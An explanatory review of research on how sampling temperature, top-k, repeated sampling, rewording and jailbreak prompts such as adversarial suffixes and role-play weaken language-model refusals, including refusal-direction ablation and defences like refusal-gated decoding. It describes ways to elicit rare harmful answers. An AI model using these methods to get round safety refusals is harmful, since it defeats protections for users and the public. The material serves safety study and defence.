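Between $T = 1$ and $T = 2$, the share of answers with a stock refusal opening fell by 25 points, while coherent non-refusals rose by only 2 points. The model might still refuse, but begin by explaining that the act is illegal instead of saying "I'm sorry, but I can't". A judge that recognized only stock openings would have reported that more than half of the refusals had disappeared at $T = 2$.

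This is consistent with the finding that an answer's first words strongly influence the rest. Earlier experiments forced the model to begin with harmful text, whereas sampling often replaces one refusing opening with another. The chance of a refusal depends on the combined probability of all refusing openings, and the model evidently has many of them.

### What changes inside the model

Howard and colleagues also looked for signs of refusal in the residual stream before the answer begins. They trained a logistic classifier on the vector at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding:

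$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

On 500 held-out prompts, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996 in all seven models. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier therefore predicts refusal almost perfectly in these models using a single direction, $w$.

However, a direction can predict refusal without causing it. The model also predicts the first word of its answer at the last prompt token, so the classifier may partly detect that word. Qwen2.5 opened 87 of its 91 greedy refusals of harmful JailbreakBench prompts with "I'm sorry, but I", which would make the first word easy to detect. The classifier worked best at layer 22 of Qwen2.5's 28, deep enough for the prediction of that word to have largely formed.

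The logit lens applies the model's final output step to vectors from earlier layers, to show when the wording of a refusal appears. In 17 of Qwen2.5's refusals, "sorry" was never the top prediction at layer 18 and first became so at layer 22 or 23. This fits the idea that late layers put a refusal into words. It doesn't show that an earlier layer made the decision, because the logit lens can miss information that the output step can't yet decode.

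A third measurement compared temperatures using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. It tracked two features associated with refusal in Qwen2.5 over the first four positions of the answer. From $T = 1$ to $T = 2$, the share of positions where the feature was active fell from 32.7% to 28.9% at layer 19 and from 48.7% to 41.4% at layer 27. Across a wider set of features, the share fell by 3.9 percentage points for the typical refusal feature and rose by 0.3 for a control feature that was active about equally often.

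The decline came from answers that opened differently from the greedy answer. On harmful prompts that got a stock refusal under greedy decoding, 57% of samples at $T = 2$ repeated the refusal's first four tokens. Another 19% began with a different known refusal opening, and the remaining 24% matched no known refusal opening. Even in the samples that began with a different known refusal opening, the layer-27 feature was active at only 26% of positions, compared with 56% in those that repeated the greedy opening.

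These features may fade because an unusual first token weakens the model's internal push to refuse. Or they may partly track stock phrases, and so fade when the wording changes even if the refusal is just as firm. An automatic description of the layer-27 feature did link it to "refusal-style wording". On JailbreakBench, 93.4% of Qwen2.5's greedy refusals survived at $T = 2$, so most of the samples that departed from the usual opening must still have been refusals. Raising these features again after an unusual opening could distinguish the two explanations, but Howard and colleagues did not run that experiment.

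### Checking the greedy answer first

Because the greedy opening usually reveals whether a model will refuse, a program can check it before sampling. Refusal-gated decoding works as follows:

1. The program processes the prompt once, stores the intermediate results, and generates an answer greedily, one token at a time.
2. After each token, it compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. "I can" could still become "I can't", so the program continues. "I can help" matches nothing, so it stops.
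3. If the text stops matching, the program discards it and samples a new answer from the original prompt at the chosen temperature, reusing the stored results.
4. If the text matches until the answer ends or reaches the length limit, the program returns the greedy refusal.

The list combines common refusal phrases with 2 to 20 openings learned from each model's own answers. The discarded text never becomes part of the new answer, so every prompt that reaches the sampling step gets the same distribution of answers as before.

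At $T = 2$, this check raised the average survival of greedy refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts with at least one non-refusal in ten tries fell from 14.5–38.2% to 1.5–11.9%. For prompts the model would answer, the check added 2% to 4% to the median response time, while writing a full greedy answer first nearly doubled it. Using the logistic classifier to skip the check on clear cases reduced the added time to at most 0.5%.

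A separate classifier that screens prompts can preserve about as many refusals, but it also flags prompts the model would have answered. One such classifier sent up to 77% of those JailbreakBench prompts to greedy decoding, so users who wanted varied answers wouldn't get them.

The remaining failures come mostly from refusals that don't sound like refusals at first. In Qwen2.5, the program missed 20% of greedy refusals and let sampling go ahead, though about four-fifths of the sampled answers were refusals anyway. Across all seven models, 37% of the missed greedy refusals opened by deflecting, for instance with sympathy or a disclaimer. Another 26% began by objecting to the request, and 25% refused explicitly but in words that weren't on the list.

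The method preserves the model's behavior under greedy decoding, including its mistakes. It adds no protection when the model's greedy response answers a harmful request, and a model that greedily refuses a harmless request will now give the same refusal every time. Compared with ordinary sampling at $T = 2$, the method lowered the share of harmless prompts that the models answered by 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. The method also has to run on the server that generates the answers, so it can't restrain someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

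### More changes of mind, but not more compliance

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) studied the lower temperatures that people normally use. Four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures and no truncation. A language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Larsen then counted how often the five answers to the same request at the same temperature received different labels.

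| Temperature | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 0$ | 9.2% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 12.0% |
| $T = 0.3$ | 15.4% | 12.7% | 9.9% | 17.6% |
| $T = 0.7$ | 20.1% | 17.2% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| $T = 1$ | 22.8% | 23.6% | 12.6% | 18.4% |

The first row should be zero, because $T = 0$ here means greedy decoding. But processors can round numbers differently when they handle requests in batches, and a tiny difference can change which token ranks first. Qwen2.5 produced five identical greedy answers for only 17.6% of requests, and Llama did so for 73.4%. The judge also labelled identical text differently, which caused at least 9 of Qwen2.5's 81 label changes at $T = 0$.

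Many of the other changes were mild. An average of 24.9% of requests received more than one label across their 20 answers. If partial help, meaning limited help with warnings, counts as refusal, the figure drops to 11.4%, so more than half of the unstable requests moved only between refusal and partial help. Copyright was by far the least stable subject. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% had fewer than 16 of their 20 answers in agreement, whereas none of the 15 self-harm requests did. Safety training may leave the line on copyright unclear, and a model near that line would be only slightly more likely to give one answer than the other.

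Labels changed more often at higher temperatures, but compliance did not rise, and its lowest average rate was 3.0%, at $T = 1$. Larsen suggested that the text may have become less coherent, which is plausible without truncation. Label changes in both directions could also contribute, as in the seven-model study, because a request that narrowly gets a harmful answer under greedy decoding will sometimes get a refusal when the model samples.

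*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for direct requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 16% of them under greedy decoding and to 12% with one sampled answer at either $T = 0.7$ or $T = 1$. The higher temperature made a difference only over many attempts. After 1,000 answers per request, at least one was harmful for 61% of requests at $T = 0.7$ and 71% at $T = 1$. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) sampled 64 answers per request and likewise found harmful answers to more requests as temperature or top-p rose. A higher temperature can therefore leave the average answer about as safe as before while making a rare harmful answer more likely to appear over repeated attempts.

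Results may differ for jailbreak prompts. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, attack success on WildJailbreak rose sharply once the temperature exceeded 0.8 in two reasoning models with extra safety training. Raising top-p or top-k had a milder effect.

### Why top-k can keep a harmful path open

A refusing token with a lead of 4 logits has a probability of 98.2% at $T = 1$. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$ keeps only that token, so the refusal is certain. But top-k sampling with $k = 5$ keeps four alternatives as well, however unlikely they are, and these will usually include the complying token.

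Lin and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with a program that searches possible answers for a harmful one instead of drawing answers at random. With top-k sampling, it found harmful answers to more than 90% of 128 requests, whether $k$ was 5, 10 or 20. With the model's default settings ($p = 0.9$ and $T = 0.6$), it found them for 24%.

A search program can deliberately follow a token with a probability of 1.8%, but an ordinary user sampling answers at random will get it about once in 56 tries. Under the default settings, random sampling with the same budget of tokens found harmful answers to 11.7% of requests, about half the search's rate. Lin and colleagues don't report this comparison for top-k, so the figure of over 90% shows that harmful answers remain possible under top-k, but not how often users would see them.

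They also identified 30 requests for which the search failed under the default settings but succeeded under others. They took this as support for Huang and colleagues' idea that safety training may fit too closely to the default decoding settings. A simpler possibility is that harmful answers to those requests were also available under the default settings, and looser settings made them quicker to find. The search ran out of time on 69.5% of requests under the default settings, which accounts for nearly all of its failures there.

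## Ten thousand answers to the same harmful request

A test that draws ten or twenty answers to each request will usually miss a harmful answer that comes up once in several thousand tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each request without changing its wording or the decoding settings. One model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests under greedy decoding, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of requests when each was sampled 10,000 times.

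### How small risks add up

Write $q$ for a request's query risk, its chance of getting a harmful answer in one try. If the request and settings stay fixed, every answer is an independent draw with the same $q$. One answer is harmless with probability $1-q$, and $k$ answers are all harmless with probability $(1-q)^k$, so

$$P(\text{at least one harmful answer in } k) = 1 - (1-q)^k \approx 1 - e^{-qk}$$

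With $q = 0.0001$, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1% for 100 answers and 63% for 10,000. The same arithmetic applies to a service with many users. If a million people a day each send a request with a query risk of one in a million, the service gives one harmful answer a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%.

A run of harmless answers is therefore weak evidence about small risks. A request with a query risk of 26% would still produce ten harmless answers in a row 5% of the time. Even 10,000 harmless answers don't rule out a risk of about 0.03% by the same standard. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) included a shallow test of this kind, with three answers per prompt at a temperature of zero. Several models showed no failures on the large majority of prompts, but answers at that temperature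 are nearly identical, so the test was unlikely to find rare failures.

### Five models and 313 requests

Angell and colleagues took 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse, and sampled 10,000 answers to each at $T = 1$ without using any jailbreak prompts. A small language model fine-tuned as a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

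| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a request once if it produced any harmful answers, whether one or 5,000, so it doesn't give the share of answers that were harmful. In a smaller test with 100 requests and 100 answers to each, 11% of requests got at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, 17% from Qwen2.5 and 5% from Phi-4. Most of the requests that Llama eventually answered must therefore have a query risk below 1%.

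Llama looks safer than Qwen2.5 after 100 answers to each request but less safe after 10,000. Angell and colleagues found that the order changes at around 1,000. To see how this can happen, suppose model A has a query risk of 10% on one request in twenty and none on the rest, while model B has a query risk of 0.1% on half of all requests. After ten answers to each request, A has given a harmful answer to 3.3% of requests and B to 0.5%. After 1,000, the figures are 5% and 32%. A still produces ten times as many harmful answers overall, so it is the worse model if most people ask only once, but B is more likely to give a harmful answer to someone prepared to ask a thousand times.

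For a single request, the chance of at least one harmful answer rises quickly towards 1 once $k$ passes $1/q$. The average over requests with very different risks rises much more gradually. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes it as well established that such averaging can produce power laws, but found that the success rates of one repeated attack don't follow a clean power law.

Researchers disagree about how many answers a test should sample. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) concluded that a moderate number often reveals most of the harmful behaviour that a test could observe in practice, because the gains shrink as the number grows. Data from *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* show why the right number depends on the tester's budget. With direct requests at $T = 1$, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 31%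 of requests within ten tries and to 71% within 1,000. The gain per extra answer fell steeply, but a tester who stopped at ten would have missed more than half of the requests that got a harmful answer within 1,000 tries.

An attacker can also change the prompt. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks* found that drawing many answers to each altered prompt makes existing attacks more successful and can change which of two models looks safer. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) altered the request at random before each try and found no significant relationship between the alterations that worked and the content of the request.

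### Estimating a rare risk from fewer answers

The main test required more than 15 million answers. To make such estimates cheaper, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which draws answers from a modified model that is harmful more often and then corrects for the modification. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives the answer $y$, let $s(y)$ be the probability that the modified model gives it, and let $H(y)$ be 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

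$$q = \sum_y p(y)\,H(y) = \sum_y s(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{s(y)}\,H(y)$$

The second sum is an average over the modified model's answers in which each harmful answer counts for $p(y)/s(y)$ instead of 1. The two sums are equal if the modified model can give every harmful answer that the original can.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the modified model gives it one time in five. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. A thousand draws from the modified model yield about 200 harmful answers, whose weights add up to 0.1. Dividing by 1,000 gives the original model's rate, 0.0001. A thousand draws from the original model would contain no harmful answer 90% of the time.

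The method has five steps:

1. Find the refusal direction $r$ with the recipe that Arditi and colleagues introduced.
2. Remove part of the direction at every layer and token position, replacing $h$ with $h - \lambda (h \cdot r)\,r$. Full directional ablation is the case $\lambda = 1$, and Angell and colleagues often used less.
3. Keep the modified model close to the original by mixing the two models' next-token probabilities and by letting the original take over after the first few tokens.
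4. Choose $\lambda$, the mixing share and the takeover point on 10% of the requests. The best settings are those that give the most probability to the harmful answers the original is likely to give.
5. Draw 1,000 answers to each request, judge them, and average the weights of the harmful ones.

The third step matters because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the two models differed by just 5% at each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of about 17,000. A few answers with huge weights would then dominate the average. Once the original model takes over, every later ratio is 1, so only the opening affects the weight.

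Most of the estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary draws, and Angell and colleagues put the saving at 10 to 20 times. But their comparison left out every request for which ordinary sampling had found nothing harmful (82% of the set for Olmo-3), so it can't validate the estimates for the safest requests. For one of these, the method estimates Phi-4's query risk at 5 in a trillion, which no feasible number of ordinary draws could confirm.

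### What the method's success says about the refusal direction

Importance sampling gives the correct estimate on average with any modified model that can produce every harmful answer the original can, so accurate estimates are no evidence that the refusal direction is special. The saving in samples is more informative. If removing the direction had produced harmful answers quite unlike the ones the original occasionally gives, those answers would have had tiny weights, and the estimates would have needed far more samples. Weakening one direction therefore seems to make the original model's own rare answers more common, as the thin-control account would predict.

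The request is identical in all 10,000 draws, so the residual stream at the end of the prompt is also identical, apart from rounding, whether the model goes on to refuse or to help. This means a weaker direction in those draws doesn't explain the rare answers. The draws diverge only when sampling selects a different token. Activity along the direction may fade after that, as some refusal features did in the seven-model experiment, but Angell and colleagues did not track it through the answers.

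They also did not compare partial ablation with other ways to build an unsafe model, such as the prompting and fine-tuning they mention. Simply instructing the model to comply might have saved as many samples. The method worked as well for sycophancy and for invented facts, using a different direction for each, in tests on two models with 20 questions per trait. Steering may therefore be an efficient way to make rare behaviour common in general, not just to weaken refusal.

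Varying the takeover point could better test whether refusal is shallow in tokens. If modifying only the first few tokens gave estimates as good as modifying the whole answer, that would support the claim. The paper's comparison varied the strength of the ablation instead.

### Rewording the request

Query risk is specific to a request's exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each request 25 times without trying to get around refusals, and then estimated the query risk of every version. Grok-3 declined to rewrite four requests on biosecurity, which left 309. The table compares each of two original requests with the riskiest of its 25 rewrites.

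| Request | Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning someone for their gender | Phi-4 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Spreading xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

Choosing the largest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, because the largest is partly a result of random error, but ordinary sampling confirmed that much of the effect is real. With 100 answers to each of 100 requests, replacing the original request with its riskiest rewrite raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5 and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

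Some rewrites also changed the request slightly. One printed example drops the second of two questions, and others shorten or soften the description of the harm. The request is still the same in most pairs, so the refusal evidently depends on wording that barely affects how harmful the request is. This is hard to explain by random sampling alone, because a rewrite changes the probabilities before any token is drawn. A risk of 28% means that the refusal was already insecure when the answer began.

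### Forecasting the worst request

Developers want to know about requests they haven't tested. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of requests whose query risk is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

The repetition formula also applies when counting requests instead of answers. If 2% of requests have a query risk above 1%, the chance that 100 new requests include at least one of these is 87%.

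To test the forecasts, Angell and colleagues pooled the 7,725 rewrites, estimated $F$ from a random 30% of them and predicted the worst risks among the rest. The predictions were close, but each request had 25 versions, so a random split puts versions of nearly every request in both groups. Only about one request in 7,500 would be wholly absent from the first group. The test shows that the forecasts carry over to new wordings of the same requests, which is easier than forecasting for new subjects. It also assumes that future users will ask the same mix of questions.

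Jones and colleagues (2025) had earlier used extreme value statistics to extrapolate to risks larger than any in the test set. They judged that measuring query risk by repeated sampling would take too much compute, so they used the probability of one hand-written harmful answer instead. Importance sampling needs less compute, and its estimates could replace that probability, since a request can have many other harmful answers.

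### What a judge's errors do over many answers

The repetition formula also applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability $f$, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $k$ answers is $1 - (1-f)^k$. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. That is about the figure for Qwen2.5 in the table.

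False successes are a problem even in much less extreme cases. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% error rate would record at least one false success on 39.5% of requests after 50 answers to each. Real judges can be far less accurate on difficult material. The judge chosen for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) flagged 37.9% of safe answers to jailbreak prompts and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. At that false-alarm rate, five safe answers would trigger at least one flag 91% of the time. The benchmark's developers considered the judge stable enough to rank systems, but an error rate that is tolerable in an average is too high when a single flag decides the outcome.

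Plain refusals are much easier to judge, so the judge's error rate in the 10,000-answer test was surely far lower. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, but they don't report having people check the answers their judge flagged. Validating the judge on harmless answers would be impractical, because it would have to classify about 300,000 of them without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that it errs less than once in 100,000. Reading a sample of the flagged answers would take much less work.

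The results limit how much judge errors could explain. The judge flagged 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3, so errors can account for at most that share of its requests. If the error rate were the same for every harmless answer, it could be at most about 2 in 100,000, which would explain no more than 18 points of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%. This limit is rough because error rates depend on the style of the answers. The judge has more chances to err on a model that often gives vague, half-helpful answers than on one that refuses curtly.

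*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks* provides the most relevant human check of the judge. Two people graded 400 answers that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged. Among greedy answers, 59% of the flags were correct. Among sampled answers that were the only one flagged in their run, 54% were correct. These answers came from attacks and were flagged at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.75 in the 10,000-answer test, so the judge's flags were probably correct more often in that test. If only 54% were correct there too, and each flagged Olmo-3 request had only one flagged answer, the true figure would be about 10% instead of 17.9%.

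Requests with several flagged answers are more reliable evidence. If each flag is wrong 46% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that five flags are all wrong is 2%. Sampling still raised success rates greatly after the paper corrected them in this way. But the errors may not be independent, since a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer is likely to wrongly flag similar answers to the same request.

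The 100-answer experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that the effect remains when people check the answers. With one answer to each request, they found no successes by any of their three judging methods, so the successes they later confirmed by hand came from repeated sampling. But a fine-tuned classifier flagged successes for 80% of requests, nearly double the estimate by hand.

The threshold and the choice of requests also affect the results. After 100 answers at $T = 1$, Llama-3.1-8B had given a harmful answer to 11% of requests in one of these studies and 56% in the other. Both used StrongREJECT judges, but with different thresholds and different sets of requests, so the percentages in such tables are best compared within one experiment.

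### Whether preference tuning leaves the tail

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that training may suppress harmful answers without firmly excluding them, but training alone can't exclude any answer. Because $e^{z_i/T}$ is always positive, a softmax gives every token some probability at every step, and so every possible answer has some probability too. Even a model with random weights would eventually write instructions for a crime. Truncation rules such as top-p can reduce some of these probabilities to exactly zero.

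The existence of a tail is therefore no argument against preference tuning. There could be one if models from the same starting point had a larger tail after preference tuning than after another kind of safety training, but none of these experiments makes that comparison. The closest results are for direct requests in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks*, which covers two ordinary chat models and two with additional safety training. The table shows the share of 100 requests that got at least one harmful answer at $T = 1$.

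| Model | 1 answer | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7% | 16% | 35% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 1% | 3% | 3% | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B trained on late refusals | 1% | 2% | 5% | 9% |

Circuit-breaker training disrupts a model's internal activity when it begins to produce harmful text. Qi and colleagues trained the late-refusal model to stop partway through a harmful answer. Both protected models have far smaller tails than the ordinary models, as we would expect if sampling a compliant opening by chance no longer guaranteed the rest of the answer. But the four models come from different generations and families, and the table doesn't include the two protected models before their extra training.

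Nguyen and colleagues sampled the ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat and, by their hand count, got at least one harmful answer to about 42% of requests within 100 tries. For the late-refusal version, the figure was 5% after the same number of tries. The two experiments used different requests, judges and decoding settings, so the gap is only suggestive. Neither study reports how often the models refused harmless requests in these tests, and a model can make harmful answers rarer simply by refusing more of everything.

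The five-model table gives little reason to blame preference tuning as such. Olmo-3-7B had the smallest tail of the five, and its training included DPO. Its developers have released checkpoints from before and after each stage, so someone could run the 10,000-answer test after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. That would show which stage shrinks the tail and whether any stage enlarges it, at least for this training recipe.

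### What leading laboratories measure

All of these models are small and open, and the strongest current models may produce rare harmful answers much less often. Their safety reports, called system cards, give averages that don't settle the question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 summarizes how often the model responded undesirably to single harmful requests, which was somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 gives the rate of harmless responses instead.

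Two different models could both average 99.9% harmless responses. One might always answer one harmful request in a thousand and never answer the rest. The other might have a 0.1% chance of answering any harmful request each time it is asked. If each request were sampled 1,000 times, the first model would give at least one harmful answer to 0.1% of requests, and the second to 63%. Developers could find and fix the gap in the first model's training, but they would see the second model's weakness only by repeating requests.

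OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to a many-sample test. Besides average rates, it reports how often the model gets through $n$ attempts without a single unsafe answer. The model improved on earlier ones in these tests, which were run without the extra safeguards that protect the public service. But the attempts come from automated attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation, so a failure could be due to either a better prompt or random variation in sampling. Repeating each request unchanged, with the same number of attempts, would separate the two.

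## What jailbreak prompts do to the refusal direction

When someone repeats a request unchanged, the model's internal state at the end of the prompt stays the same and only the random sampling of the answer differs. A jailbreak prompt changes that state before the answer begins. The thin-control account predicts that jailbreak prompts succeed by leaving the refusal direction inactive, even if the model still represents the request as harmful. Several experiments support this for some kinds of jailbreak prompt. Other kinds seem to keep the model from representing the request as harmful, and one kind gets harmful answers even though the refusal direction is active.

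### What avoiding a direction can mean

Let $r$ be the refusal direction, with length 1, and suppose a jailbreak prompt moves the residual stream from $h$ to $h + d$. The component along $r$ becomes

$$(h + d)\cdot r = h \cdot r + d \cdot r$$

If $d$ is perpendicular to $r$, the last term is zero and the component along $r$ doesn't change. A prompt therefore can't switch off refusal at a given layer just by pushing the stream in such a direction.

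A jailbreak prompt could lower the component of the model's activations along the refusal direction $r$. It could also act earlier and keep the model from recognizing harm, so that nothing raises the component. Or it could leave the component high while something later outweighs it, such as a strong push towards opening with "Sure". A researcher who measures only $r$ can't tell whether the prompt blocked the refusal or kept the model from recognizing harm, because the component is low in both cases.

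A large push perpendicular to $r$ could weaken the signal that later layers receive without changing $h \cdot r$, because models rescale the stream to a standard size before each attention or MLP step. Suppose $r$ = (1, 0) and the stream is (3, 0). Adding a perpendicular push of (0, 4) gives (3, 4), which has length 5. The raw component along $r$ is still 3, but after rescaling to length 1 it falls from 1 to 0.6. This is only reasoning from the arithmetic, and none of the experiments below tested whether a jailbreak prompt works this way. But many of them report the cosine between the stream and $r$, which is the normalized component, so a drop in their figures could come from a smaller raw component along $r$ or from a larger perpendicular one.

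### Prompts that lower the refusal signal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* gave the first direct evidence, using one adversarial suffix in one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful instructions that the model refuses, each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction was high for the plain instructions and stayed high with the random suffix, but it fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix.

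The eight attention heads that write most strongly along the refusal direction $r$ normally attend to the instruction. With the adversarial suffix, they attended to the suffix instead and wrote much less along $r$. The suffix seems to work by diverting the attention of the heads that would otherwise carry information about the harmful request to the end of the prompt.

Arditi and colleagues did not test whether restoring the signal brought refusal back, so the drop could be a result of the model's decision to comply rather than its cause. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that jailbreak and harmless prompts may look alike at the last token simply because the model is about to accept both.

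The drop also occurs with other jailbreak prompts. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) found that all six kinds of jailbreak prompt it tested, including optimized suffixes, persuasion and role-play, lowered the cosine, averaged over all layers, by up to 83%. The paper doesn't report the drop separately for the prompts that worked, so a prompt might lower the cosine considerably and still get a refusal. The same attacks had very uneven results, with one succeeding on 89.5% of requests to Gemma-2-2B and on none to Llama-3-8B.

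*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) separated successful jailbreaks from failed ones. Harmful instructions reworded to look harmless got past refusal 70% of the time in both models it tested. When the rewording failed, the models' refusal features changed little, which suggests that the size of the drop in those features matters. In *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) found that prompts optimized to move a small model's internal state out of its refusal region usually got past refusal.

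### Registering harm and deciding to refuse

A chat program wraps each request in a template, so a few fixed tokens follow the user's last word and introduce the model's answer. Zhao and colleagues compared the residual stream at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the template. In their three models, removing the closing template tokens cut refusals of harmful instructions from 96–100% to 59–85%, so those tokens evidently help produce refusals.

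Researchers used the models' mistakes to find out what the residual stream carries at two positions, the end of the instruction and the end of the chat template that follows it. At each position, they averaged the stream over harmful requests that a model had refused and over harmless ones it had accepted, then checked which average each mistake resembled. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model had wrongly accepted resembled the refused harmful ones, and harmless requests that it had wrongly refused resembled the accepted harmless ones. At the end of the template, mistakes instead resembled the requests that had received the same response, although in Llama-2 this happened only in later layers. The earlier position therefore mainly reflects whether a request is harmful, and the later one whether the model will refuse it.

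Each position gives a direction. In Llama-2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either one to harmless requests could make a model refuse. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94% at its best layer, and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on refusals in the other two models.

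Since both directions can cause refusals, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. They followed each request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the correct answer, "No", also resembles a refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, steering against the harmfulness direction produced "No", while steering against the refusal direction did not. This is good causal evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's assessment of the request, and that the refusal direction mainly affects whether its answer sounds like a refusal.

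The harmfulness signal can then show which jailbreak prompts hide the harm from the model. Zhao and colleagues scored each prompt by whether the model's state at the end of the instruction was closer, on average across layers, to the average state for harmful instructions or for harmless ones. They proposed this score as a safety filter. Its accuracy on successful jailbreak prompts is also the share of those prompts that the model still represented as harmful.

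| Model | Adversarial suffix | Persuasion | Jailbreak template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

Suffixes almost never kept the score from detecting the harm, but persuasive rewording often did. The score also correctly classified 78.5% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused, so it doesn't simply label everything harmful. But the cut-off of zero is somewhat arbitrary, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. A long template may also contain alarming text of its own that keeps the score high.

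*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-1.5B reacts to harm itself or to alarming words, using 120 prompts of each type. When trigger words were removed from harmful prompts, the model still refused all of them, and a classifier that detects harm from the model's activations still gave them an average score of 0.98. Harmless prompts with alarming words scored only 0.23 on average, but the model refused 59% of them. In this model, at least, hiding the harm would take more than replacing a few words, and alarming words can cause a refusal without making the request register as harmful.

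### Restoring the signal under role-play

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) provides the missing test, which is to put the signal back. The study paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and in the same form, then placed both in four role-play settings. Across four models, role-play lowered refusal rates for the harmful requests from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%.

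For each position, they computed the difference in means between the harmful and harmless requests, once without role-play ($\mu$) and once with it ($\delta$). They then measured how much of the original difference remained:

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot \mu}{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means the difference is as large as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. For requests the model no longer refused, $\rho$ in late layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens just before the answer. Because $\rho$ uses the raw streams, rescaling alone can't explain the fall. The model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones while reading them, but most of that distinction was gone by the time the answer began.

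Even when the models still refused, $\rho$ just before the answer was only 0.26 to 0.30, so a model can refuse after losing about 70% of this difference. Role-play seems to weaken a graded signal until it is too small to cause a refusal, rather than simply switching it off.

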